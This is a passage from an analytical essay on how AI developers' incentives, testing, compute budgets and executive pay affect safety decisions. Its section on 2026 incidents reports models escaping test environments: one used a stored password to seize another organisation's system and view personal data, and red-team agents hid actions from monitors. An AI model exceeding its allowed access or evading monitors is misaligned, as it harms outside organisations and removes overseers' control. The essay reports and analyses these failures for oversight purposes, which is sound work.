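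Outsiders rarely see the documents unless a lawsuit makes them public, as one did at DuPont. According to Tech Brew, the independent investigation into the allegations behind Sam Altman's brief removal from OpenAI in November 2023 did not produce a written report. Most judgments about AI developers therefore have to be provisional.

### Signs that justify a closer look

Some signs of skimping are visible from outside, or at least to a director who asks. Each also has an innocent explanation.

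- The company cuts testing time to meet a release date. It may have automated the tests.
- A safety team does not get the computing power that managers promised it. Chips may have been short for everyone.
- The company publishes its safety report after the release. It may have finished the tests in time and written them up slowly.
- The company rewrites a commitment just as it begins to bind. It may have learned that the old rule was a bad one.
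- A safety post stays empty. Few people may be qualified for it.

Suppose that 30 per cent of developers skimp, and that they cut testing time before 60 per cent of their releases, while other developers do so before 20 per cent. An investigator who sees one cut should raise the estimated chance of skimping from 30 to 56 per cent, which justifies asking for the documents but not making an accusation. A second sign with the same 60 and 20 per cent rates would raise the chance to 79 per cent, but only if it were independent of the first. A shortage of chips could both shorten a test and leave a safety team without its promised share of them, and the second sign would then add little.

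### The computing power that OpenAI promised one team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Goldman (2024) cites a report, published the day Leike explained his departure, that OpenAI had dissolved the team.

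*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team's computing budget never came near 20 per cent. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

The wording of the promise was ambiguous. It could mean that the team could use a fifth of the 2023 chips throughout the four years, or that it would get a fifth in total, spread over the four years at 5 per cent a year. If OpenAI's computing power then tripled, that 5 per cent would be less than 2 per cent of the new amount, so a share of 1 to 2 per cent might come close to keeping the promise. Few people who heard the promise in 2023 can have understood it that way, and the refusals that Kahn's sources describe suggest that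 the team didn't either.

The team's leaders kept asking for chips, so whoever refused their requests knew about the shortfall. Fortune (2024) reports that Leike publicly said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This suggests that the chips went to projects with a more immediate reward, but no public document shows who made the decisions or what targets those people had to meet.

It is harder to say whether the promised 20 per cent would have raised the firm's value. Alignment research may take years to produce anything useful, and rivals can read the results. Promising a fixed share before knowing what the research will need may also look rash. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) tests that concern in a mathematical model of a developer that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes its models more capable.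 Among the fixed shares tested, committing early did little harm unless the safety work also made the models more capable. However, the model minimises the risk of catastrophe for society, so it cannot show that the promise would have raised OpenAI's value.

The closest comparison from a rival is Anthropic's figure of about 6 per cent of its research computing power for all safety work in one week of July 2026. The two companies measured different things three years apart, but the comparison suggests that 20 per cent for a single team was a lot, even for a developer that stresses safety. OpenAI may therefore have been sensible to fall short of 20 per cent. Stopping at 1 or 2 per cent is harder to defend, especially as the broken promise probably led some staff to leave. Fortune names eight more safety researchers who had left by August 2024, including the co-founder John Schulman, though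 they did not necessarily all leave because of a lack of computing power.

OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz about the unmet promise. It said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research organisation so that they would no longer work separately. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw possible merit in this but thought critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. Safety researchers who work beside product teams may influence more decisions. But once they have no budget of their own, it is hard to tell whether managers are underfunding them. Altman told the New Yorker in 2026 that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

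There is strong evidence of a broken promise but weaker evidence of skimping, because nobody outside the company knows what the missing chips would have achieved or who gained from using them elsewhere.

### Shorter tests and late reports in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to check new models for dangerous abilities, down from months. One of the eight said that testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023. Some of those checking a new model, o3, had less than a week. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, also wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time.

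OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation could well explain part of the drop in testing time, since a program can do overnight what a team once did by hand. It explains less of the drop for outside testers, who often need to explore a model before they know what to look for.

Whether more time would have been worth the cost depends on the model. Suppose a three-week delay costs the developer $60 million and an incident would cost it $2 billion. The delay is worth it if it cuts the chance of an incident by more than 3 percentage points. Few people would expect three more weeks to cut the risk that much for a small update to a familiar model. They might expect it for a model with new abilities, but the developer has to decide before it knows which kind of model it has.

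The people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition, which affects owners as well as managers. An investigator would want the original test plan, the date someone shortened it, and any messages in which the testers asked for more time. If the company shortened the plan after announcing the release date, and the person who shortened it had a bonus that depended on that date, the case that this was skimping would be fairly strong.

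Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available in March 2025. The company said the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. If so, publishing the report late saved Google almost no testing work. The delay harmed outsiders more than it harmed the product, because customers were using the model before anyone outside Google could judge the tests. Late publication also makes it easier for a manager to drop a test unnoticed. A director can check for this by comparing the date of each result with the release date.

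### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its safety policy to stop training a model that reached a certain level of ability unless the company could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor reports that Anthropic replaced this rule with more flexible responses. One executive explained it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

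The executive's reason resembles the racing example, in which a developer gains from a measure only if its rival adopts it too. In that position, a manager loyal to the owners would withdraw a promise to adopt the measure alone, even if doing so greatly harmed the public.

This defence ignores the promise's value to the firm. Customers, regulators and researchers may have chosen Anthropic partly because of it, and they will probably give less weight to its next promise. The timing also matters. If Anthropic's own forecasts from late 2025 showed the next model reaching the threshold within months, the company withdrew the rule just before it would have constrained the company. If the threshold was years away, Anthropic gave up little by changing the rule, but competition also gave it less reason to hurry.

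Anthropic's founders stood to gain from avoiding a pause. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that each of the seven planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the listing. Those shares were worth about $280 million per founder at the final price of $83, given in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). But each founder kept roughly 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion. If dropping the promise raised the share price by 1 per cent, a founder would gain about $3 million on the shares sold and $200 million on the rest, but would lose the $200 million if an incident later brought the price back down. Their interests in February were therefore closer to those of long-term owners than to those of a manager about to sell everything. This could change because, according to Mint, founders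 can sell or give away 98 per cent of their shares before losing their say in the founders' special share.

Semafor reports that the chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had also suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. He runs a rival with a different board and different pay, so his agreement is some evidence that the race drove the decision. The evidence is not strong, because Google owns shares in Anthropic and any developer may find it convenient to say that only a government can slow it down.

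In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic still won't slow down by itself, but it will let outside evaluators work inside the company. Based on the public record, Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise looks more like a firm putting its own interests ahead of society's than like managers cheating the owners. Anthropic's internal forecasts could change that conclusion.

### The tests that let models out in 2026

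In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports from the October prospectus that four of Anthropic's models reached real computer systems outside their tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. In one case an early version of a model was working on a task that had no solution. It found a stored password and used it to take control of another organisation's system, where it changed settings and saw an individual's personal data.

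Anthropic said that an outside testing partner had left internet access on, although the instructions required it to be off. It found no evidence that the models had deliberately tried to escape human oversight. If this account is right, leaving the connection on was an honest mistake rather than a decision to save money, so it was not skimping. Managers may still have skimped on checks that would have caught the mistake. A short program that tries to reach the internet before each test, and cancels the test if it succeeds, would cost almost nothing, so it would have been worth the expense to the firm on nearly any estimate of the risk.

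Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether anyone proposed such a check. The dates of the incidents would also help show whether managers skimped. A manager who learned of one breach and let similar tests continue without a new check would be much harder to defend than one who learned of all the breaches at once.

OpenAI has described its own gap more openly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that, before the attack, the company's monitoring of its agents concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run and test in which models could use tools. The company now monitors all such runs for its more capable models. Programs examine the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system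 raising a concern. It estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of running the models it covers.

The incomplete coverage could have been a reasonable saving. Suppose, for simplicity, that monitoring takes a fifth of each run's computing power. A year of monitoring then uses as much computing power as about ten weeks of the runs. If each incident stopped only those runs for two weeks, monitoring would have to prevent five incidents a year to save as much computing power as it used. But an incident can stop much more than the runs that caused it. If the unmonitored runs used only a fifth of the computing power that later stood idle, preventing a single two-week stop would save about as much as a year of monitoring uses. This comparison leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and the harm to Hugging Face.

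Whether partial monitoring was skimping or a sound decision depends on how likely OpenAI's managers thought an escape was. In one account of an internal test, OpenAI says that earlier models would stop when they met a restriction, while a newer one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside its limits. Managers who had seen only the earlier models might honestly have expected partial monitoring to be enough. They could no longer claim this once they learned how the newer model behaved. An investigator should therefore establish when the people who set the monitoring rules first saw results like these.

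Two rivals with different owners and boards made similar mistakes within months of each other. That makes it less likely that one manager's bonus explains either case. Shared ignorance could explain both, and so could a race that left the companies too little time to check their test environments.

### The pauses, and the release that OpenAI held back

On 20 July, after the attack, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It stopped some of its research models from running code or using the internet. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The company said the stricter security had brought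 "great cost and delays" to its research.

These pauses were partial. Some work resumed quickly under tighter limits, and OpenAI says it moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. On 7 August, when it concluded that its unreleased Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, it extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework at the time. The rewrite came while OpenAI was making its safeguards stricter, though rewriting a framework can be a sign of skimping. Comparing the old and new texts would show whether the rewrite removed any duty.

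A second pause began in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research environment. The agents used previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in the settings to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It said the agents had found no easy route to the internet that also hid their activity from its monitors.

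The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October.

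The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits its users set. The decision probably weakened OpenAI's market position. thezvi, writing after Anthropic's filing, judged that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available and would remain so at least until OpenAI released version 6.2.

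Anthropic has made similar decisions. It said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also reassigned engineers, which takes them away from work that customers would notice sooner. According to its prospectus, Anthropic also delayed training a new base model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic warned that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue.

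### Good incentives, or a reaction to exposure

The four questions also apply to a manager who adopts a safety measure. A pause is good evidence of sound incentives if the manager gave something up for it and decided on it before outsiders could have forced it.

The timing of OpenAI's first pause counts against it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. By then customers, regulators and possible plaintiffs would have wanted to know what the company was doing about it, so even a chief executive who cared only about the share price might have paused. OpenAI says the pause carried out its promise to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently protect. That may be sincere, but the promise did not lead to full monitoring before the attack.

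The extra monitoring of Astra on 7 August is better evidence, because it followed OpenAI's own finding about a model that nobody outside the company could use. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence still, because an internal test prompted the decision and releasing the model on time would have brought in revenue. But after a summer of bad publicity, another escape would have harmed OpenAI far more than the first, so the decision may show only that public exposure had given the company more reason to be careful.

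Anthropic's managers seem to have had little publicity motive for the month-long delay, since the public learned of it from a legally required document. But theft of the weights would give a rival or a foreign government the company's most valuable property, so preventing it directly benefits the owners, including managers with large shareholdings. The delay therefore shows that Anthropic's managers will make a real sacrifice to protect the firm's value, but it is weak evidence of what they would do if most of the harm fell on other people.

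A reaction to exposure can still prevent the next incident of the same kind. The July attack left traces and its victim noticed it, but nothing in the 2026 record shows how managers would respond to evidence that many people had each been harmed slightly.

The pauses also show that the companies' leaders can stop a training run when they choose, so an executive can no longer easily claim otherwise. Whether the new habits last will depend on what the companies do when attention fades and monitoring still takes a fifth of the computing power it covers. A director could ask each quarter which runs went without monitoring, who approved the exception and what release date that person was working towards.

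Anthropic's listing in November put Amodei and his colleagues under a new kind of pressure, a daily share price. EconoTimes reports that on the first day of trading he promised not to let business or political pressure set the pace of development. By December only a few weeks had passed, too short a time to test the promise.

### What outsiders can learn about safety budgets and staff

Four public figures describe how much computing power developers give to safety, and no two of them measure the same thing.

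| Figure | Share of what | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, promised in 2023 | The computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, over four years | OpenAI |
| About 1–2%, delivered to that team | OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware | The New Yorker, through Tech Brew |
| About 6%, in one week of July 2026 | The computing power Anthropic used for AI research | Anthropic |
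| About 20%, in August 2026 | The computing power used to run the models that OpenAI monitors | OpenAI |

A developer that uses half its computing power to serve customers and 3 per cent of it for safety can truthfully report that safety gets either 3 per cent of all its computing power or 6 per cent of the computing power it uses for research. It can also choose which week's figure to report. If it runs large safety tests just before each release, safety's share will be much higher that week than the next.

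Developers also have to decide what counts as safety. Training a model not to cheat on its tasks makes it less likely to cause harm, but it also makes it better at programming, so customers will pay more for it. If one company counts this work as safety and another counts it as product development, their figures will differ even if they do the same work. A manager who wants to report a higher safety share can relabel work without reallocating any chips.

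Even a fair figure leaves out what the company gave up. Gan's model separates two sources of extra computing power for safety. Taking it from customers reduces services now, while taking it from research delays more capable models and gives safety researchers more time before they arrive. Under his baseline assumptions, taking it from customers, most heavily at the start, cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75 per cent to 51 per cent, or from 25 per cent to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower. This is within one percentage point of the best rule he tested that also takes from research. The starting probabilities are assumptions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The source still matters inside a company, because the head of product and the head of research will each want the chips to come from the other's work, and they are left to fight over it if the board approves a safety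 budget without deciding who gives them up.

Staff numbers are no easier to compare. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi, but that total does not show how many work on safety or how senior those people are. OpenAI had a superalignment team in early 2024 but not by June, although some of its members were still doing similar work. Departures are easier to follow because people announce them, but they can also mislead, since journalists may report the resignations of five safety researchers from a company that hired ten in the same period.

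The organisations that check AI developers are small by comparison. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, runs on a $36 million grant. Anthropic spends more than that on computing and infrastructure each day, at the rate The Indian Express gives for the first half of 2026.

An outsider comparing two developers would need to know what share of its total computing power each used for safety over a full quarter, with the same definition of safety work. The amount that safety teams requested would be at least as informative as the amount they received, because a team that asked for 5 per cent and got it may be in a better position than one that asked for 20 per cent and got 6. A board can get both figures from its own company without waiting for rivals to publish theirs.

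## Setting pay, holding periods and clawbacks

A board that wants its managers to adopt the $100 million system can change how long they must keep their shares, what their bonuses reward, how much of their pay depends on those bonuses, and when the company takes money back.

### How long managers must hold their shares

A three-year holding period is slightly too short to change the decision of the chief executive who plans to sell after two years. By then the system has saved an expected $99.5 million, about $0.5 million less than it cost. After four years, the expected savings exceed the cost by $27 million. A chief executive with one per cent of the shares would lose about $5,000 by installing the system under the three-year rule and gain about $268,000 under the four-year rule.

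A four-year holding period also leaves some room for error. The chief executive would still accept the system if it cost as much as $127 million, or if it cut the yearly chance of an incident by only 1.6 percentage points instead of 2. But these figures assume that the firm pays for an incident in the year it happens. If the firm pays a year later, a chief executive with a four-year holding period counts only about $90 million of savings and refuses again, so the board would need a five-year rule. A board can estimate the right period by adding the time a measure takes to pay for itself to the time incidents take to become known.

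The holding period has to run from the decision, not from the day the company granted the shares. Under a four-year rule that starts at each grant, a chief executive who has been in the job for six years can already sell the oldest shares. Suppose half of the chief executive's shares are locked up for four years from the decision and the other half can be sold after two. The gain on the first half doesn't quite cover the loss on the second, so the chief executive still refuses the safety measure. The board would have to lock up a little over 53 per cent of the shares for four years to change that.

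Managers must also keep holding their shares after they leave. If the rule ends on the last day in office, a chief executive who expects to leave in two years can sell in two years, even if the contract sets a longer holding period. Such a rule rewards resigning, and the reward is largest for a manager who knows about a problem that investors have not yet discovered. In 2009 the finance professor Sanjai Bhagat and the law professor Roberta Romano proposed that executives be required to keep their shares for two to four years after leaving. Two years would be just enough for a chief executive who makes the decision two years before leaving, because the shares would then be held for four years after the decision.

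Former managers would then lose money from their successors' mistakes. Managers might ask for higher pay in return, or become too cautious in their last years on the job. A company can reduce this problem by letting them sell a fixed part of their shares each year after they leave, as long as they keep enough to lose money if their own decisions turn out badly.

Anthropic's restrictions on selling are much shorter than four years. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that the company's lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a fixed time after a listing, lets the founders transfer up to 29 per cent of their shares after about six months and the rest after a year at the latest. Companies use lock-ups mainly to stop heavy selling from depressing the share price, so the terms are unlikely to suit safety decisions. Someone who holds shares for one year counts only $36 million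 of the system's savings. The founders have so far kept nearly all their shares, but the lock-up will not require them to do so for long.

Anthropic's staff can sell sooner, but with less freedom to choose when. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results. Most must then commit in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale. Many have to wait 60 days between making this commitment and selling. An engineer subject to this wait who sees an alarming test result cannot sell before the news gets out, if it gets out within two months. The wait helps with cases like the three-week test, where the harm may appear quickly, but not with security work whose benefits come over several years.

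### Shares that founders have promised to give away

Giving shares away can shorten a holding period just as selling them does. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80 per cent of their shares to charity. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and leaves their timing and recipients open.

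Each founder holds about 1.4 per cent of the company. If the owners lose $52 million because the developer refused the $100 million system, a founder who keeps every share loses about $730,000. A founder who has given away 80 per cent of those shares loses about $150,000. A personal gain of $200,000 from an early release would then be enough to make a purely selfish founder refuse the system.

Founders who give away this much probably care what the charity receives, so they still have a reason to protect the value of the shares while the charity keeps them. If the charity sells the shares at once, neither it nor the founder bears the later losses. Founders can also choose when to give. The finance professor David Yermack found in 2009 that chief executives who gave shares to their own family foundations often did so just before the price fell. A board could avoid both problems by asking founders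 to donate shares on the condition that the charity keeps them for the holding period, though the charity would then have to wait for its money.

### What to reward

Suppose the head of product earns a $600,000 bonus for releasing the new model on the first of the month, and the board wants to make sure the three-week test goes ahead. The board could add a bonus of up to $400,000 based on a safety score, with 90 per cent paid if the test is run and 70 per cent if it is skipped. It could also keep both bonuses but pay neither unless the test is complete. Or it could replace both with a higher salary.

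| Pay scheme | Bonus for running the test | Bonus for skipping it | Gain from skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release bonus only | $0 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Release bonus and safety score | $360,000 | $880,000 | $520,000 |
| Both, but only if the test is complete | $360,000 | $0 | −$360,000 |
| Higher salary, no bonuses | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The safety score hardly changes the decision, because the head of product can make up for a worse score by releasing on time. The board would have to raise the safety bonus above $3 million for a 20 per cent cut in it to cost the head of product more than missing the release date.

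Making the test a condition for any bonus works much better here, but the board must be able to say exactly what counts as a complete test. Otherwise the team will run a shorter one and call it complete. Someone who does not share in the release bonus should define the test and confirm the result. A condition also gives managers no reason to do more than it requires, and once they have missed it, they have no bonus left to lose that year. Directors may be reluctant to enforce the condition against a manager whose year was otherwise excellent. If they waive it once, managers will expect them to do so again.

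A fixed salary removes the financial reward for skipping safety tests without adding one for running them. It suits managers whose professional standards would lead them to test properly when they aren't paid to hurry. It also avoids the multitask problem, in which paying for measured tasks draws effort away from unmeasured ones. But it doesn't remove the incentive to skip tests for a head of product who wants the prestige of releasing first.

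A board can also leave safety spending out of the profit figure it uses to calculate bonuses. Otherwise, managers who receive 0.1 per cent of the year's profit would earn $100,000 by cutting $100 million of safety spending. Bouwmeester and Matthaei, in *The link between executive remuneration incentives and regulatory noncompliance*, cite a 2021 study by Gencer which found fewer violations where companies excluded certain cost savings from executives' rewards. But managers would then want to label as much spending as possible "safety", so the board would have to check what they had labelled.

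### Measures that reward a quiet year

Counting incidents is a poor way to measure safety when incidents are rare. If the board pays the chief executive $1 million for each quiet year, installing the $100 million system raises the expected bonus by only $20,000 a year. The bonus would have to be $30 million to outweigh, within a year, a one-off personal gain of $600,000, and the board would nearly always pay it, whatever the chief executive did.

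Transocean shows how such a measure can go wrong. It owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig where an explosion killed 11 people in April 2010. Safety made up a quarter of the formula for its executives' yearly bonuses, and the company measured it by how often workers were injured and how serious incidents could have been. Transocean told shareholders that 2010 was its best year ever for safety by these measures. The executives received part of their safety bonuses and, after a public outcry, gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

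The company may well have calculated the figures correctly. An injury rate for thousands of workers depends mostly on slips, falls and crushed fingers, so it is a poor guide to whether a well will blow out. A developer could make the same mistake by scoring its managers on how often its chatbot gives harmful answers, since that score would not measure whether a model can break out of its test environment. For the previous year, Transocean had withheld executives' bonuses altogether after four workers died. This was closer to making bonuses conditional on safety than to scoring it, and it did not prevent the disaster a few months later.

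Managers have more control over the work that prevents incidents than over whether incidents occur. A developer could measure the share of training runs it monitors, the number of known weaknesses nobody has repaired, or the share of requested computing power that safety teams received. These figures change every quarter, so a board can learn from them without waiting for a disaster. Managers can still manipulate them, for example by closing alerts without investigating. The board can help prevent this by occasionally changing the measures and checking a few alerts itself.

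Any bonus that falls when an incident occurs also gives managers a reason not to report incidents. Suppose reporting an incident costs a manager a $360,000 bonus, while hiding it costs the manager $5 million if someone finds out. The manager can expect to gain by hiding it unless the chance of discovery is above about 7 per cent. The board can help by protecting the bonus of anyone who reports a problem promptly, but it shouldn't forgive the decision that caused it. *Incentives for Corporate Misconduct, Executive Salaries, and Voluntary Compliance Programs* describes a similar danger with companies. If the authorities cut the fine for a company that reports its own misconduct, the company may profit from the misconduct first and report it later.

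### Microsoft's bonus for security

Microsoft relies on its directors' judgement instead of a formula. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted, including those of senior American officials. The following April a government review board called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft then announced that, from July 2024, cybersecurity work would determine a third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's yearly bonus.

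The chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked the board to reduce his bonus for the year that had just ended, and received about $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose to $79 million because most of it came in shares. Even if his whole $10.7 million bonus had depended on individual performance, a third of it would have been less than 5 per cent of his total pay. The scheme probably affects Nadella more by making him explain his security record to the board than by changing his pay.

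The results of Microsoft's security bonus are hard to judge. In July 2025 hackers used flaws in the company's SharePoint software to break into many organisations, including American government agencies. But nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the bonus, and some of the flawed code may have been written before it was introduced.

Broader studies leave similar doubts. Minor, whose study linked options to environmental violations, later studied large American companies with Caroline Flammer and Bryan Hong. They found that firm value rose and emissions fell after companies tied executive pay to social and environmental goals. But companies choose when to adopt such goals, and some may do so when they are already improving. The study also covered many goals besides safety. A stronger test would assign safety bonuses to some executives at random, but few boards would agree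 to that.

### How much pay should depend on performance

Some evidence supports relying more on salary. Bouwmeester and Matthaei combined data on executive pay with a database of about 660,000 fines that American authorities imposed between 2000 and 2025. Companies broke the rules more often when shares and options made up more of their executives' pay, and less often when fixed pay was higher for the size of the company. The study covered only companies that had paid at least one fine, and the association it found does not prove that changing the pay would change the behaviour.

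Salaries also have a drawback for the owners, because a manager who receives only a salary loses nothing when the share price falls and may care too little about firm value in general. A sensible compromise for most managers is a good salary and shares they must hold for a long time, with no bonus for meeting release dates.

Few companies reward executives for anything to do with AI. Pearl Meyer's *AI in Incentive Plans* reports that 58 of about 2,500 public companies mentioned AI in their executive incentive schemes in 2026. Pearl Meyer advises companies on executive pay, so it has an interest in persuading boards that the subject needs attention. Most of the 58 include AI in broader goals, and only about seven have a separate measure for it. Nearly all the examples reward managers for adopting AI quickly. One industrial company replaced an environmental, social and governance measure with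 one for the use of AI, worth about 5 per cent of the yearly bonus. A few examples also mention governance, and at one organisation an executive's goals include managing the risks of AI.

Most of these companies use AI that others have built. Pay at companies that develop AI looks different, mainly because several of their leaders already own large stakes in them.

| Company | Chief executive's reported pay | What further awards of shares depend on |
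|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $18.0 million in 2025 | Staying in the job and, for some awards, the stock market listing |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | $54,080 in 2025 | A market value of $7.5 trillion and a million people on Mars |
| Alphabet | $10.9 million in 2025, including $8.8 million for security | Staying in the job and, for some awards, how the shares perform against those of other large companies |
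| Microsoft | $79 million in the year to June 2024 | Staying in the job and, for some awards, business growth |
| Meta | About $27 million in 2024, nearly all for security and travel | No regular awards, as Zuckerberg already owns about 13 per cent |
| OpenAI | About $76,000 in 2023 | No shares in the October 2025 restructuring |

The figures for SpaceX and Alphabet come from The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*. Apart from Microsoft's bonus for security, none of the reported terms depends on safety. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*, the performance condition on Anthropic's 2026 awards was that the registration of its shares for the listing took effect. A manager could meet that condition without doing any safety work.

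Musk's award resembles an option with a very high strike price. It pays nothing if SpaceX merely does well, so by itself it favours large gambles over measures that prevent losses. His existing shares have the opposite effect, because he would lose an enormous amount if SpaceX failed.

Anthropic's options are much less likely to encourage gambling. Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei received options in 2025 with a strike price of $2.38, and more in February 2026 at $17.66. At the listing price of $83, the shares would have to lose 79 per cent of their value before the newer options became worthless, so an incident that halved the share price would cost him money on every option. Options with a strike price of $83 would give him less reason to be careful, so a board that wants to preserve this incentive should grant shares instead.

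Yearly pay hardly matters to Anthropic's founders. When the share price moves by 1 per cent, each of them gains or loses $200 million, more than ten times Amodei's pay for 2025. A pay committee can do little about shares the founders already own unless they agree to restrictions, as they did when they signed the lock-up. The terms of new awards matter more for executives and researchers the company hires from now on.

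If Sam Altman owns no shares in OpenAI, a holding period gives the board no influence over him. A director would have to look instead at his reputation, his wish to keep the job, and any investments he has in companies that do business with OpenAI. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027, so a prospectus with full details of its executives' pay may be some time away.

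### What the company can take back

A clawback lets the company recover money from a manager who has already sold their shares. In the running example, the chief executive gains $306,000 by refusing the system and selling after two years. Refusing the system raises the chance of an incident by 2 percentage points in each of years three to five, so a clawback triggered by an incident in those years has to be at least $7.4 million to cancel the gain. If the chief executive held 1 per cent of a developer worth $100 billion, the shares would be worth $1 billion, and the company would need to recover less than 1 per cent of what the chief executive received.

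That calculation assumes the company enforces the clawback after every incident, even if the chief executive installed the system. If the clawback applies only when the chief executive refused a safety measure without good reason, $5 million is enough, because installing the system removes the whole risk of repayment. This version is also fairer to a careful manager who has bad luck. But the directors must be able to work out later what the chief executive knew, and they may prefer not to accuse a former colleague.

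Boards should be careful about combining a large clawback with a long holding period. A chief executive who keeps the shares for five years already has a reason to install the system, and the threat of losing another $7.4 million could cause the same overspending as fear of dismissal.

A board can cancel pay that a manager has not yet received much more easily than it can recover money the manager has spent. After the scandal over unauthorised accounts at Wells Fargo, the board took back $69 million from the former chief executive, John Stumpf, and $67 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches. Much of this was unvested shares and unexercised options. The board acted in 2016 and 2017, although newspapers had reported on the sales pressure in 2013.

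British regulators made delayed pay compulsory for bankers after the 2008 financial crisis. From 2016, senior managers had to wait up to eight years for parts of their bonuses, and banks had to be able to claw a bonus back for at least seven years after awarding it. In October 2025 the regulators shortened the wait to four years, partly to help British banks compete for staff. In a laboratory experiment, Bank of England researchers found that people took less risk when a bad result could cancel their bonus, but the effect weakened when they had to reach a performance target to earn one. A clawback might likewise have less effect at an AI developer that keeps a large bonus for meeting release dates.

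The event that triggers a clawback matters as much as its size. Financial Express reports that Anthropic can recover executives' pay after a financial restatement, which is a correction to a company's published accounts. American stock exchanges require listed companies to have such a policy, but it need only cover pay that depended on financial results or the share price. Most of the Anthropic executives' pay is equity that vests with time, so a policy that met only this minimum would not cover it. A clawback triggered only by a restatement would also not apply if a model escaped and caused billions of dollars of damage but the accounts contained no errors.

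Stricter accounting rules can make managers take more risk elsewhere. *Managers vs. Regulators* (Hannes 2013) gives the example of a manager whose options have a strike price of $50, the current share price. A safe project would raise the price to $55. A risky one has an equal chance of raising it to $65 or lowering it to $35. The manager earns $5 per option from the safe project and an average of $7.50 from the risky one. If the manager can also inflate the share price by 20 per cent through misleading accounts, the safe project pays $16 and the risky one an average of $14, so the manager chooses the safe project. If a regulator stops the misleading accounts, the manager will prefer the risky project again.

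Hannes concludes that regulators should prevent manipulation and curb excessive risk-taking at the same time. A 2015 study by Lilian Chan and colleagues supports the general concern. It found that after American companies adopted clawbacks for accounting errors, their managers manipulated the accounts less but cut more spending on things such as research to improve short-term results. Managers at an AI developer could easily cut safety work in the same way.

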